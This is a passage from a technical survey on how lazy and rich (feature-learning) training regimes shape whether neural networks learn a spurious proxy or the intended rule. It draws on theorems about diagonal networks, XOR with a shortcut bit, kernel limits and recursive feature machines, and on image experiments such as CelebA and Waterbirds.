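In the rich regime, training changes the eigenvalues that determine which rule a model learns. Theorists can follow that change exactly only in very simple networks, and in one of the simplest, the example with a proxy and an intended feature has a different outcome.

### Small initial weights and the L1 norm

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a network that computes

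f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ, with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

This diagonal linear network can represent exactly the same functions as linear regression, but gradient descent adjusts u and v rather than β. Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at α, so the initial output is zero. The tangent kernel at the start is 8α²(x·x′), a multiple of the ordinary linear kernel.

If α is very large, the kernel hardly changes, and training ends at the fit with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). If α is close to zero, training ends at the fit with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values. No kernel has the L1 norm as its norm. For any α in between, Woodworth and colleagues prove that the network minimises Σ q(βᵢ/α²) among the functions that fit the data, where

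q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

q(z) behaves like z² near zero and like |z| log|z| far from zero. A small α makes βᵢ/α² large, so the penalty is close to the L1 norm.

In the two-feature example, where the proxy is twice as large as the intended feature, the proxy alone fits the data with an L1 norm of 0.5. The lazy solution (0.4, 0.2) has an L1 norm of 0.6, and the intended feature alone has a norm of 1. The solution in the rich limit therefore uses only the proxy.

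The path between the two limits has a simple formula. The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, so uᵢ grows exponentially, at a rate set by the size of feature i and the remaining error. If c denotes the error accumulated over training, the result is

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(c·xᵢ), so β₁/β₂ = sinh(2c)/sinh(c) = 2cosh(c).

The requirement 2β₁ + β₂ = 1 then determines c from α.

| Initial scale α | c | Weight on proxy | Weight on intended feature | Output on conflicting input |
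|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 | −0.60 |
| 0.24 | 1 | 0.430 | 0.139 | −0.72 |
| 0.093 | 2 | 0.469 | 0.062 | −0.88 |
| 0.013 | 4 | 0.495 | 0.009 | −0.98 |
| Towards 0 | Towards infinity | 0.500 | 0 | −1 |

For small α the intended feature's weight is about 0.7α, so as the initial weights shrink, the network comes to rely on the proxy alone. The proxy's small initial advantage reinforces itself during training. At α = 0.093, the ratio of the proxy's tangent-kernel eigenvalue to the intended feature's rises from 4 to about 29.

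The same process helps if the intended feature is stronger than the proxy. Suppose we multiply the intended feature by three, which makes it the larger of the two. On a conflicting input, the lazy model then outputs about +0.38, and the rich limit outputs the correct value, +1. Small initial weights make the model rely more on the stronger feature, so whether they help depends on whether that feature is the intended one.

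Repeating a feature matters less in the rich regime than in the lazy one. Under the L2 norm, four identical copies of the original intended feature tie with the proxy, because spreading a weight over four copies reduces the sum of squares. It does not reduce the sum of absolute values, so the L1 norm still selects only the proxy. An intended rule that appears weakly in many features therefore influences a lazy model more than a rich one, at least in this network.

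Woodworth and colleagues point out that a moderately large α gets very close to the L2 solution, but in general α must be exponentially small to get close to the L1 solution. This is hard to see in the two-feature example because one feature is twice the size of the other. If the sizes are 1.1 and 1, an α of 0.01 gives weights in the ratio 2.2 to 1, and a ratio of 50 to 1 requires an α below a billionth. When competing features are close in strength, real training probably falls somewhere between the two limits.

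The L1 preference for few features is often useful. If the correct rule depends on only r of d inputs, the L1 solution generalises well from roughly r log d examples, while the L2 solution needs a number proportional to d. However, the few features that the L1 solution uses may not be the intended ones.

### A shortcut that blocks XOR

Unlike a diagonal network, which can only re-weight its inputs, a two-layer ReLU network can build new features from them. The standard test for this is the XOR rule. The inputs are d random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two bits differ. Neither bit alone is correlated with the label.

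Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns this rule from about d examples, up to powers of log d. Standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers at once on the logistic loss, using a fresh batch of examples at each step. In the proof, many neurons first grow towards the XOR directions almost independently of each other. Once those directions dominate, each neuron's output weight and input weights reinforce one another, and the neurons aligned with those directions outgrow the rest.

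*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) adds a shortcut to this problem. A third bit, x₃, equals the label in all but a fraction q of the examples. The examples where it matches form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. The label is still −x₁x₂ in both groups, so a network that learned XOR would make no errors in either.

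If q shrinks fast enough as d grows, the network learns to answer with x₃ almost everywhere instead of learning XOR. After about (log d)/η steps with learning rate η, its accuracy is at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ on the majority group and at most d⁻ᶜ on the minority group, for some constant c. Ordinary training accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, since it also tends to 100%.

The proof divides training into phases. Write θ for the initial size of each neuron.

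In the first steps of training, each neuron's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight. About half the neurons start with mismatched signs, so their weights on x₃ have to pass through zero. This takes only about √(log d/d)/η steps.

Next comes exponential growth, for about (log log d)/η steps. At each step the weight on x₃ gains an amount proportional to

η(|w₃| + θ),

while the part of the neuron that points towards the XOR signal gains at most about

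η|w_sig| + ηθ/√d,

ignoring powers of log d in the last term. Both quantities compound at a similar rate, but the shortcut's constant push is larger by a factor of about √d.

This head start arises because, while the network's output is close to zero, the gradient depends mostly on correlations with the label. The shortcut bit has a correlation of 1 − 2q and the two signal bits have none. The part of the gradient that favours XOR comes only from the kink in the ReLU. Its size depends on how often the other bits leave a neuron close enough to its threshold for the signal bits to decide whether it fires, which is rare with d random bits and a small signal component.

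The last phase takes up most of the training. By now the network outputs about +γ times the label on majority examples and −γ times the label on minority ones. Majority examples contain the XOR rule too, but their large margins make their gradients tiny, so they barely contribute to learning it. This is the gradient starvation that Pezeshki and colleagues described, occurring here in a network that can learn features. Minority examples still have large gradients, but the training set contains few such examples.

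The condition on q comes from this phase. The weight on x₃ keeps changing by about

η w₃ (e^(−γ) − q)

per step once γ is large. The proof needs this to stay positive until γ reaches about log log d, where e^(−γ) is 1/log d. The minority share must therefore be much smaller than 1/log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this an extreme correlation. The earlier phases need no such condition: with a constant minority share, the network still picks up the shortcut before the signal.

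The claim that the sample size would suffice for XOR alone also needs qualifying. If the initial weights are only moderately small (one over a power of log d), each batch has as many examples as Glasgow's, but the run is shorter than hers by a factor of log log d. If the weights are much smaller, the run is as long as hers, but the batches must be far larger. The failure is more striking in the second case because the network sees more data, though the tiny initial weights also slow the learning of XOR.

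### When the minority group is larger

No theorem yet covers the case of constant q. In simulations with 100 bits and 10 neurons, the signal stayed suppressed when the minority share was 10%. With a larger share, the weights on x₃ grew, overshot and shrank again, and around step 500 several neurons began to learn the XOR signal. The network ended up with some neurons for the signal and others for the shortcut, which it never entirely lost, and its accuracy became perfect on both groups.

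LaBonte and Muthukumar explain this with an idealised model of one neuron. Without any signal, the shortcut's margin settles at

γ* = log((1 − q)/q),

where the pull from the majority and the push from the minority cancel. From there a small signal component grows exponentially at the rate

2q(1 − q)γ*

per unit of training time, with time measured as learning rate times steps. Suppose the signal component starts at 0.01. It overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of time if q is 10%, 59 units if q is 1% and 404 units if q is 0.1%.

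In this model, any positive share of minority examples is enough, given sufficient training time. The main theorem establishes only that the network relies on x₃ for as long as learning XOR by itself would take, not that it would do so forever. Longer training can make up for having fewer conflicting examples, and vice versa. However, a single neuron is a drastic simplification, and the formula for the crossing time ignores the signal's effect on the margins until just before the crossing.

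### What a kernel learns from the same data

A kernel can't learn XOR at the sample size where the network can. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) proved this for random bits and a broad class of nonlinearities in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*. If the number of examples is well above dˢ and well below dˢ⁺¹, random-feature ridge regression with enough features learns the part of the target with degree up to s and predicts zero for the rest. No other method based on the same kernel does better.

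Their theorem shows that the error falls in steps as the number of examples grows. For example, the inputs might be spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with the target's parts of degree one to four carrying 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of its variance. The error is then 60% of the variance with between d and d² examples, 20% between d² and d³, and 10% between d³ and d⁴, and it vanishes only beyond d⁴. The number of random features limits the model in the same way, and the smaller of the two numbers determines the error.

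The XOR rule has degree two and no linear part. With fewer than about d² examples (a million for 1,000 bits), the model's squared error is therefore as large as if it always output zero. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that the same limit applies to every kernel that treats all input directions alike, including the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network. According to *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024), learning XOR in the lazy regime takes d² gradient steps as well as d² examples.

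*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves a gap between kernels and trained networks in classification error, which is less demanding than squared error because only the sign of the output matters. The data are closely related to XOR: the first two coordinates are (±1, 0) for one class and (0, ±1) for the other, and the remaining d − 2 are random bits. With at most d² examples, any function built from the tangent kernel's similarities to the training inputs misclassifies at least a constant fraction of new inputs. A two-layer network at the global minimum of a lightly penalised logistic loss has an error of at most about √(d/n) with n examples. Four neurons are enough to separate these classes. The kernel averages over infinitely many random neurons, and concentrating its weight on the few useful ones would require a very large norm.

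These kernel theorems don't cover LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, in which x₃ is correlated with a product of two other bits. On that data, the best linear fit to the label is (1 − 2q)x₃, which is right on every majority example and wrong on every minority one. A fixed kernel trained on about d examples would very likely behave the same way.

Lazy and rich networks would then make the same mistakes for different reasons. The kernel fails on the minority because it cannot learn XOR from that many examples, with or without a shortcut. The rich network fails because of the shortcut, and would learn the right rule from the same number of examples if x₃ were not correlated with the label. Removing that correlation would stop the kernel from giving confident wrong answers, but it still would not learn the rule. A matching error rate is therefore weak evidence that a kernel explains a network's failure.

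### Shortcuts more complex than one bit

The shortcut in the XOR theorem is about as simple as a feature can be. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) vary the shortcut's complexity. Their core feature is a parity, meaning a product of several bits, and their spurious feature is a parity of fewer bits drawn from a separate set. The two features agree in all but a fraction q of examples. Qiu et al. train a two-layer ReLU network of width 100 on a continuous supply of new data, and support their experiments with calculations for separate stages of training.

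At initialisation some neurons receive gradients that distinguish the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones. For n bits in total, a core parity of degree k and a spurious parity of degree r, the spurious gradient is larger than the core gradient by a factor of about

(1 − 2q)·n^((k − r)/2).

With degrees of 10 and 4, one of the cases they trained, this equals n³(1 − 2q). The network therefore learns the spurious feature first unless that feature's correlation with the label is extremely weak.

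Once the network has learned the spurious feature, it learns the core feature more slowly. If part of the network already makes the best possible prediction from the spurious feature alone, the gradient for the core feature is 4q(1 − q) times what it would be if the spurious feature were uncorrelated with the label. That prediction has the margin γ* = log((1 − q)/q) from the idealised XOR model. At this margin, each majority example has a gradient proportional to q and each minority example has one proportional to 1 − q. Weighted by group size, these add up to 2q(1 − q), compared with ½ for a network that outputs zero.

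This factor is 0.84 when the minority share is 30%, 0.36 at 10% and 0.04 at 1%. This pattern fits the training results of Qiu and colleagues, where the time to learn the core feature hardly depended on the correlation until the correlation was strong, and then rose steeply. Even with a 1% minority, the network eventually learned the core parity perfectly. A spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one still delayed learning. With a limited dataset, slower learning also meant worse final performance.

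Late in training, most neurons specialised in either core or spurious bits. The spurious neurons stayed in place even after the network had mastered the core feature, unless the correlation was weak (a minority share of around 40%). The loss function helps to explain why. If the core neurons contribute a margin of γ_c and the spurious ones γ_s, the average loss is

(1 − q) log(1 + e^(−γ_c − γ_s)) + q log(1 + e^(−γ_c + γ_s)).

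With a minority share of 10% and no core margin, the best spurious margin is 2.2. It falls to 1.3 when the core margin reaches 2. However large the core margin grows, the best spurious margin never drops below 1.1, half its original value, because the logistic loss is always lower with some extra confidence on the larger group. Once the core margin reaches 2, minority predictions have the right sign but a smaller margin than majority predictions.

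Because the two kinds of neuron are largely separate, retraining only the output weights on data with equal groups can reduce the influence of the spurious feature without learning new features. In the experiments, retraining did this by shrinking the output weights of the spurious neurons relative to those of the core neurons. This requires the network to have already learned the core feature. In the regime of the XOR theorem it hasn't, so retraining the output weights would help little.

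The order of learning is also not always as clear as in the parity case. Qiu and colleagues tested staircase functions, which take the sign of sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term makes the next one easier to learn. The network learned parts of the core and spurious features at the same time. Several debiasing methods train a model briefly, treat the examples it gets wrong as the minority group, and give them more weight afterwards. On the staircase data, the guessed and real minority groups always overlapped by less than half, measured as the share of examples in either group that were in both. These methods depend on the shortcut being much simpler than the intended rule.

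### Dependence on a single direction

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) allows much more general inputs than parity problems, where every feature is a product of bits. Given the label, the coordinates of the input are independent of each other. One coordinate separates the classes linearly, with values of at least g for one class and at most −g for the other, for some g ≥ 1. No other coordinate separates them linearly, but at least one does so with a more complicated boundary, for example by being near zero for one class and near ±1 for the other.

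An infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network in the rich regime provably ends up as a function of the linearly separable coordinate alone, provided training converges and some technical conditions hold. All its neurons collapse into two groups, one for each sign of that coordinate. This happens no matter how many other coordinates could have classified the data perfectly, and replacing all of those other coordinates with values from another example leaves the output unchanged.

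The proof uses an earlier result by Chizat and Bach that such training converges to the classifier with the largest margin for a fixed total size of the weights. Concentrating the neurons on the linear coordinate gives the largest margin, much as concentrating weight on the larger feature gave the smallest L1 norm in the diagonal network. Both theorems cover the case where the network fits every training example and no examples conflict, so nothing in the data counteracts this concentration.

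This dependence also occurs in the lazy regime. Morwani and colleagues also analyse the infinite-width tangent kernel on a special dataset in which the linear coordinate is ±g and each of the others is ±1 for one class and 0 for the other. If g is at least 7 and small compared with √d, the predicted class again depends only on the linear coordinate. This result is weaker because it covers only one dataset and establishes the dependence for the predicted class but not for the size of the output. In their measurements, image classifiers also depended on a few directions in both regimes.

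In the rich regime, the first-layer weights align with the few directions that matter, so one can read those directions off the trained weights. In the lazy regime, the weights stay close to random, and the restriction to those directions appears only in the function the network computes. Someone who inspects a lazy network's weights for signs of a shortcut could easily miss it.

### From a slight advantage to a perfect rule

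The XOR results show that a network can need far fewer examples than a kernel. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) ask whether the kernel must still do at least slightly better than always outputting zero when the network learns a task. They call the reduction in error relative to this baseline a model's edge. With labels of ±1 and half the squared error as the loss, the baseline error is 0.5.

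The example is again a parity, the product of k unknown bits out of n. Most inputs are uniformly random, but in a small fraction α of them each bit is +1 three quarters of the time. Because of this bias, each bit in the product has a correlation of α/2ᵏ⁻¹ with the label, and every other bit has a correlation a quarter as large.

The network in this construction starts as a linear function with all its weights at zero. A suitable gradient step moves the weights of the relevant bits to about 4/n and the others to about 1/n. A fixed part of the network then multiplies the bits whose weights exceed 3/n, so the network computes the parity exactly after this single step.

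The tangent kernel at initialisation is the linear kernel, and its edge is at most α/2, which can be made as small as one likes. If k is about log n, any kernel whose feature count or norm grows only polynomially in n has at most a tiny edge on at least one such parity. Because the network is hand-made, Malach and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network on parities of 7 bits out of 128. It learned them when α was positive, while the bound on the error of kernels stayed close to 0.5.

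But a small edge is not the same as none. They prove that if gradient descent starts from a network that outputs zero everywhere, and reliably improves on that output, the tangent kernel must have an edge of at least

τ²/(2G²)

for this loss. Here τ is the error that training tolerates in each gradient, and G bounds the size of the network's outputs and gradients. If the gradient at the start were smaller than τ, an estimate of zero would be accurate enough, and training might never move. If it is larger, a small step along it improves the network, and for a small step the network and its linearisation agree.

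If a network's initial output is not zero, gradient descent can succeed even when the tangent kernel at initialisation has an edge of exactly zero.

These theorems limit what a kernel's failure can show about misgeneralisation. Even if a kernel does hardly better than chance on the intended rule, a network may still learn it, since a faint correlation may be enough for the network to find the right bits. The kernel is more informative about the first step, which it shares with the network. For 7-bit parities with α = 0.1, each relevant bit has a correlation of about 0.0016 with the label. A shortcut bit that matched the label in 90% of examples would have a correlation of 0.8, roughly 500 times as large, and would dominate that step.

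### Recursive feature machines

Between a fixed kernel and a full network lies a kernel that updates itself. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, introduced recursive feature machines, which alternate between two operations. The similarity between two inputs depends on the distance

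√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)),

where M starts as the identity matrix. The machine fits the labels by ordinary kernel regression. It then computes the gradient of the fitted function with respect to the input at each training point, and sets M to the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ, the average gradient outer product. Directions along which the output changes a lot count for more in the next round, and directions that the function ignores fade out. A few rounds are usually enough.

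Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that something similar happens in every layer of a fully connected network. The product of a trained layer's weight matrix with its own transpose should be roughly proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's input. They support this with experiments, not a general proof, and argue that it explains why spurious features emerge and why networks tend to learn simple ones. The argument makes sense for a shortcut, because a function that relies on a corner of the image has a large gradient there, so the update magnifies that corner whether or not it is related to the correct label.

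The updates in the two-feature example can be worked out by hand. With a linear kernel the gradient is the same at every input, so using the full matrix M would keep every later fit in the direction of the first. Keeping only the diagonal of M, which re-weights each feature by its squared weight, is more instructive. If r is the ratio of the proxy's weight to the intended feature's weight, each round replaces r with 2r². The ratio goes from 2 to 8 to 128, and the output on a conflicting input goes from −0.60 to −0.88 to −0.99. One kernel update has about the same effect as shrinking the diagonal network's initial weights to 0.093.

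A few conflicting examples can push this process in either direction. We fit the earlier data, in which 2% of the examples have conflicting features, with a ridge penalty of ρ per example. After each round, we rescale the diagonal of M so that its entries sum to two, which keeps the penalty comparable across rounds.

| Ridge ρ | First fit (proxy, intended) | Conflict output, first fit | Conflict output after many rounds |
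|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30, 0.32 | −0.28 | +0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.31, 0.29 | −0.33 | −0.91 |

The first fits are nearly the same, and both are wrong on conflicting inputs, but the updates then move them to opposite rules. The outcome changes at a ridge of about 0.34, where the two weights are equal. Below that, the intended feature has the larger weight, but the proxy still determines the prediction on conflicting inputs because its values are twice as large. With no ridge, the first fit is already the intended rule, and the updates don't change it.

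In this model, a slight change in the ridge decides which rule the model learns, whereas with a fixed kernel it would change the output only slightly. If networks amplify features in a similar way, a kernel calculation could describe the start of training accurately but still predict the wrong final rule whenever two features are close.

Each round is still a kernel regression, which makes these machines much easier to analyse than networks. But the exact error formulas for kernels don't automatically apply, because they assume a kernel chosen without using the labels, and from the second round onwards M depends on the labels of the same training set.

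Self-updating kernels would likely struggle on problems like XOR with a shortcut. With about d examples, the first fit would probably be close to (1 − 2q)x₃. Its gradient points entirely along x₃, so the updated kernel would magnify the shortcut and shrink the two bits that determine the label. Later rounds would then be less likely to find XOR than the first.

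## Experiments that switch feature learning on and off

One way to test whether feature learning makes real networks depend more on a shortcut is to train the same network twice from the same initial weights. In one run the features adapt as usual, and in the other a large scale factor α keeps them nearly fixed.

### One network, three values of α

George and colleagues made this comparison in 2022 by training ResNet-18 with α = 0.5 (stronger feature learning), α = 1 (ordinary training) and α = 100 (nearly lazy training). On CIFAR-10, they confirmed that the tangent kernel and the on-off pattern of the ReLU units barely changed at α = 100 but changed steadily at α = 1.

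In their first test, the network had to predict whether the person in a CelebA portrait is blond. In these portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so gender is a spurious cue. They trained the network from random weights on 20,000 images. To measure how much it relied on gender, they built a balanced set with 180 images each of blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women.

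The second test used 4,795 images from Waterbirds. Because this dataset is small, training started from a network that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and given a new final layer. The balanced set again had 180 images from each of the four combinations of bird and background.

Early in training, the lazy run relied less on the cue in both tests. When the runs had reached the same accuracy on images that fitted the spurious correlation, the lazy one was more accurate on images that didn't and on the balanced test images. Later the three runs converged, though the two richer ones were slightly more accurate on Waterbirds. George and colleagues present these accuracies as curves and give no figures for the gaps. With 360 balanced images outside the correlation, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about two points, so the slight late advantage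 may be noise.

The factor α changes the speed of training as well as the regime. On CIFAR-10, the lazy run took 1,000 passes through the data and the ordinary run took 200. George and colleagues therefore compare runs at equal progress instead of after equal numbers of steps. To check whether slow training alone could produce the difference, they varied the learning rate of an ordinary run by a factor of 10,000 in an experiment with mislabelled images. The order in which it learned the examples hardly changed. They did not repeat this check on CelebA or Waterbirds.

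The lazy runs also started from different kinds of features. On CelebA the nearly fixed features came from random weights, as in the theory, while on Waterbirds they had been learned in pretraining on ImageNet. The early result was the same in both cases, which makes it less likely to be specific to one starting point.

### Why labels affect the order of learning

George and colleagues explain the early difference with a model they can solve. The model is linear in its inputs, f(x) = θ·x, but its coefficients are squares of the trained weights. Along the k-th singular direction of the training inputs, the coefficient is θ_k = w_k²/2. Let μ_k be the squared singular value, which measures how much the inputs vary along this direction, and θ*_k the coefficient that fits the labels. In the rich regime, gradient descent in very small steps changes the coefficient at the rate

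2μ_k θ_k (θ*_k − θ_k).

In the lazy regime, the first θ_k stays at its initial value θ⁰_k:

2μ_k θ⁰_k (θ*_k − θ_k).

The lazy model therefore learns direction k at a speed proportional to μ_k θ⁰_k, which doesn't involve the labels. In the rich model, a small coefficient grows exponentially at a rate proportional to μ_k θ*_k, which measures how strongly the inputs along that direction correlate with the labels.

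Feature learning can reverse the order in which a model learns two directions. Suppose that the directions have μ = 4 and μ = 1, that the coefficients θ* fitting the labels are 0.25 and 4, and that both learned coefficients start from the same small value. The lazy model learns the first direction four times as fast as the second. The products μθ* are 1 and 4, so the rich model learns the second direction about four times as fast as the first.

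The rich model also comes closer to learning its directions one at a time than the lazy model, whose coefficients all start moving at once. In the rich model, a coefficient that starts very small grows exponentially but stays near zero at first, and stronger directions may already have been learned by the time it becomes large.

George and colleagues model a spurious correlation by giving each input a spurious number, a weaker core number and a little noise of its own. The spurious number equals the label in the majority group and minus the label in the minority group. The core number is always λ times the label, with λ below 1. With λ = 0.5, a 10% minority and negligible noise, the labels depend on two directions, whose values of μ differ by a factor of about 15. Fitting only the stronger direction gives an output of 0.89 times the label on majority examples and −0.57 times the label on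 minority ones.

When the majority output reaches 0.81 times the label, the minority output is −0.30 times the label in the lazy model and −0.52 times the label in a rich model with very small initial weights. Both models are wrong on the minority at this stage, but the lazy one is closer to the right answer because the weaker direction has already begun to correct its output.

Both models end at the same solution, which agrees with the late convergence on the photographs. But they do so by construction, because each direction that matters has only one coefficient that fits the labels. The quadratic model therefore explains a difference in the order of learning but doesn't show whether the final rules of real networks differ. In the diagonal network of Woodworth and colleagues, many combinations of weights fitted the data, and the size of the initial weights changed the final rule. In the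 XOR problem of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the outcome also varied, depending on training time and the number of conflicting examples.

### Comparisons since 2022

Three values of α are not enough to show how reliance on a cue varies between the extremes. Later work on ordinary accuracy suggests that the middle of the range can behave differently from either end. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, varied the output scale and the learning rate together for several image classifiers on CIFAR-100, and compared only networks that had reached 99% training accuracy. In one case, strengthening feature learning raised the best test accuracy from 53.57% at the default scale to 59.76%, but strengthening it further lowered accuracy. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that intermediate regimes can generalise best, depending on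 the task.

A gain in average accuracy may leave reliance on a shortcut unchanged. If a cue predicts the label in 95% of images, a model that gets 98% of those right and only 40% of the others still averages 95%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports this pattern in trained networks, where overall training and validation accuracy was high but accuracy on minority groups in the validation and test data was consistently poor. Some networks classified every minority example in the training set correctly because they had overfitted. Experiments on feature learning therefore need to report accuracy on new examples from each group separately to support conclusions about spurious correlations.

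*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) does report group accuracy, and its result appears to conflict with the early CelebA curves. It compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Networks trained with Adam learned richer features and had better worst-group accuracy on several datasets with spurious correlations, including the blond-hair recognition task. However, "richer" here means using more of the available features. A network can move far from its initial tangent kernel and still use only one feature, as the networks of Morwani and colleagues did.

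A single scale from lazy to rich may be too coarse. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of output scaling on VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and measured how easily the classes could be separated in the last layer. They found distinct stages and strategies of feature learning within what the usual measures would treat as one regime. Two rich networks could therefore rely on a shortcut to different degrees. Lim and colleagues showed that shortcuts can also dominate the output of a lazy network, whose tangent kernel is fixed, even after convergence.

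### Rules that only rich networks extend

Feature learning has a clearer advantage when the training data leave a gap and no shortcut competes with the intended rule. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained small networks on pairs of angles, each given as its cosine and sine. The correct output was 1 if exactly one angle lay in the upper half of its circle and 0 otherwise, which is XOR applied to continuous inputs.

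The training data left out a square patch of angle pairs. Networks with small initial weights, which put them in the rich regime, extended the rule to the missing patch, but networks with large initial weights did not.

The trained weights suggest why. The XOR rule depends only on the signs of the two sines, and the rich networks put almost no weight on the cosines. The angles 30° and 150° have the same sine, so a network that ignores cosines treats them as the same input. If the training data cover 150° but not 30°, it still answers correctly at 30°. The lazy networks' hidden layers kept random mixtures of all four inputs, which distinguish 30° from 150°, and nothing in the training data taught the networks to treat the two angles alike.

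The failure in the earlier XOR theorems came from a shortage of examples, but here, even with more examples from outside the patch, the lazy network's fixed kernel would still determine its predictions inside the patch. The rich network's tendency to rely on few inputs happens to match the intended rule. In the two-feature example, the same tendency made small initial weights harmful, because the one feature the network kept was the proxy. The angle experiment used synthetic inputs and networks with at most 100 neurons in a hidden layer, so it demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often that mechanism matters in photographs.

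A task with symbols gives a similar result. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) trains networks to judge whether two symbols are the same. Rich networks learned parallel and antiparallel weights for the two symbols, which let them compare any pair. Lazy networks cannot learn this arrangement and relied on statistical associations instead. The paper's bound implies that, at worst, lazy networks need a number of training symbols proportional to the square of the input dimension to keep test error low.

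### Forgetting when the data change

The training distribution stays the same in all these experiments. If it changes during training, features that adapt to the new data can damage what the network learned from the old data. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) measured this damage while training residual networks on a sequence of tasks.

The tangent kernel describes how forgetting happens. Let e be the label minus the output. While the network trains on new examples, the squared error on an old example, with the factor of one half, changes at a rate proportional to

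−e_old Σ K(x_old, x_new) e_new,

where K is the current tangent kernel and the sum runs over the new examples. If K is zero between the old and new inputs, training on the new ones leaves the old predictions alone.

Graldi and colleagues varied feature learning with a parameter γ₀, which is close to 0 for lazy training and 1 for rich training. When networks learned all the CIFAR-10 classes together, more feature learning always reduced the test error. When the classes arrived as successive tasks, forgetting stayed low up to a certain γ₀ and then rose sharply. Wider networks forgot less, but only below this value. Average accuracy after the last task was highest at γ₀ ≈ 0.1, and this optimum was about the same at every width.

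The transition may be sharp partly because of the learning rate. Graldi and colleagues scale the learning rate in proportion to γ₀², and they suggest that this could make it too large in the rich regime. Like α, γ₀ controls feature learning but also affects how fast the weights move.

The best γ₀ was closer to 1 when the tasks were more similar. With five tasks of 40 classes each, from a set of small ImageNet images, strengthening feature learning beyond a certain point reduced forgetting. The first task had apparently produced features that the later tasks could reuse, so those features changed little afterwards. Graldi and colleagues call this a pretraining effect. Feature learning is therefore harmful here mainly when the old and new tasks need different features.

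Forgetting comes from further training, so it is a separate problem from error under covariate shift. A network could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### How well kernels predict ordinary accuracy

If a fixed kernel can't predict a network's accuracy on ordinary test data, its predictions about rarer inputs need independent support. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) tested accuracy on ordinary data with a convolutional network that distinguished dogs from horses. The images came from a generative model trained to produce images like those in CIFAR-10, which provided enough data to measure how the error falls as the training set grows.

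They fitted the power law n^(−β) to the test error, where n is the number of training images. The table lists β and how many times larger the training set would have to be to halve the error, if the fitted law continued to hold.

| Model | Exponent β | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
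| The network's own tangent kernel at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Fixed kernel taken after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | about 840 times |
| Fixed kernel taken after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | about 1,270 times |

Because the network's exponent differs from those of its initial kernels, the kernels' disadvantage grows with the amount of data. This gap persisted under moderate changes to width and learning rate. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. A learning rate three times higher gave 0.333, and one ten times lower gave 0.262. At a fixed sample size, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

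A kernel taken from a trained network already contains information from thousands of labelled images, so it probably does well with few examples and has less to gain from more. This would explain the low exponents in the last two rows. Vyas and colleagues found that the kernel kept improving as they trained the network on more images before extracting it, so the low exponents do not mean that training makes the kernel worse. No kernel from a fixed stage of training reproduced the network's exponent.

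A kernel extracted again for each training-set size does much better. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n images, extracted its final tangent kernel and fitted that kernel to the same n images. The kernel's accuracy was close to the network's at every n they tried. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, found the same agreement in polynomial regression, for several widths and across lazy and rich settings. They trained 400 networks for each combination of settings, so the match is unlikely to depend on a lucky initialisation.

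This regularity is more useful for diagnosis than for prediction, because getting the final kernel requires training the network first. One could check the kernel's leading eigenfunctions for a spurious feature and then apply the fixed-kernel tools to them. But these studies compare average errors, and two models with the same average error can fail on different groups. Researchers would need to test separately whether the final kernel also reproduces a network's minority-group errors.

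The initial kernel describes the start of training. In one experiment by Vyas and colleagues, the network and its initial kernel behaved very similarly for about 140 batches, roughly half a pass through the data, and then diverged.

### What a linearised network still ranks correctly

A kernel may predict which of two tasks is harder even when it mispredicts the size of the error. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested this by keeping the CIFAR-10 images and replacing their labels. In each new task, the label was the sign of one eigenfunction of the initial tangent kernel. Both the linearised and the ordinary networks were less accurate on tasks with smaller eigenvalues. The ordinary networks also took longer to fit these tasks and moved further from their initial weights.

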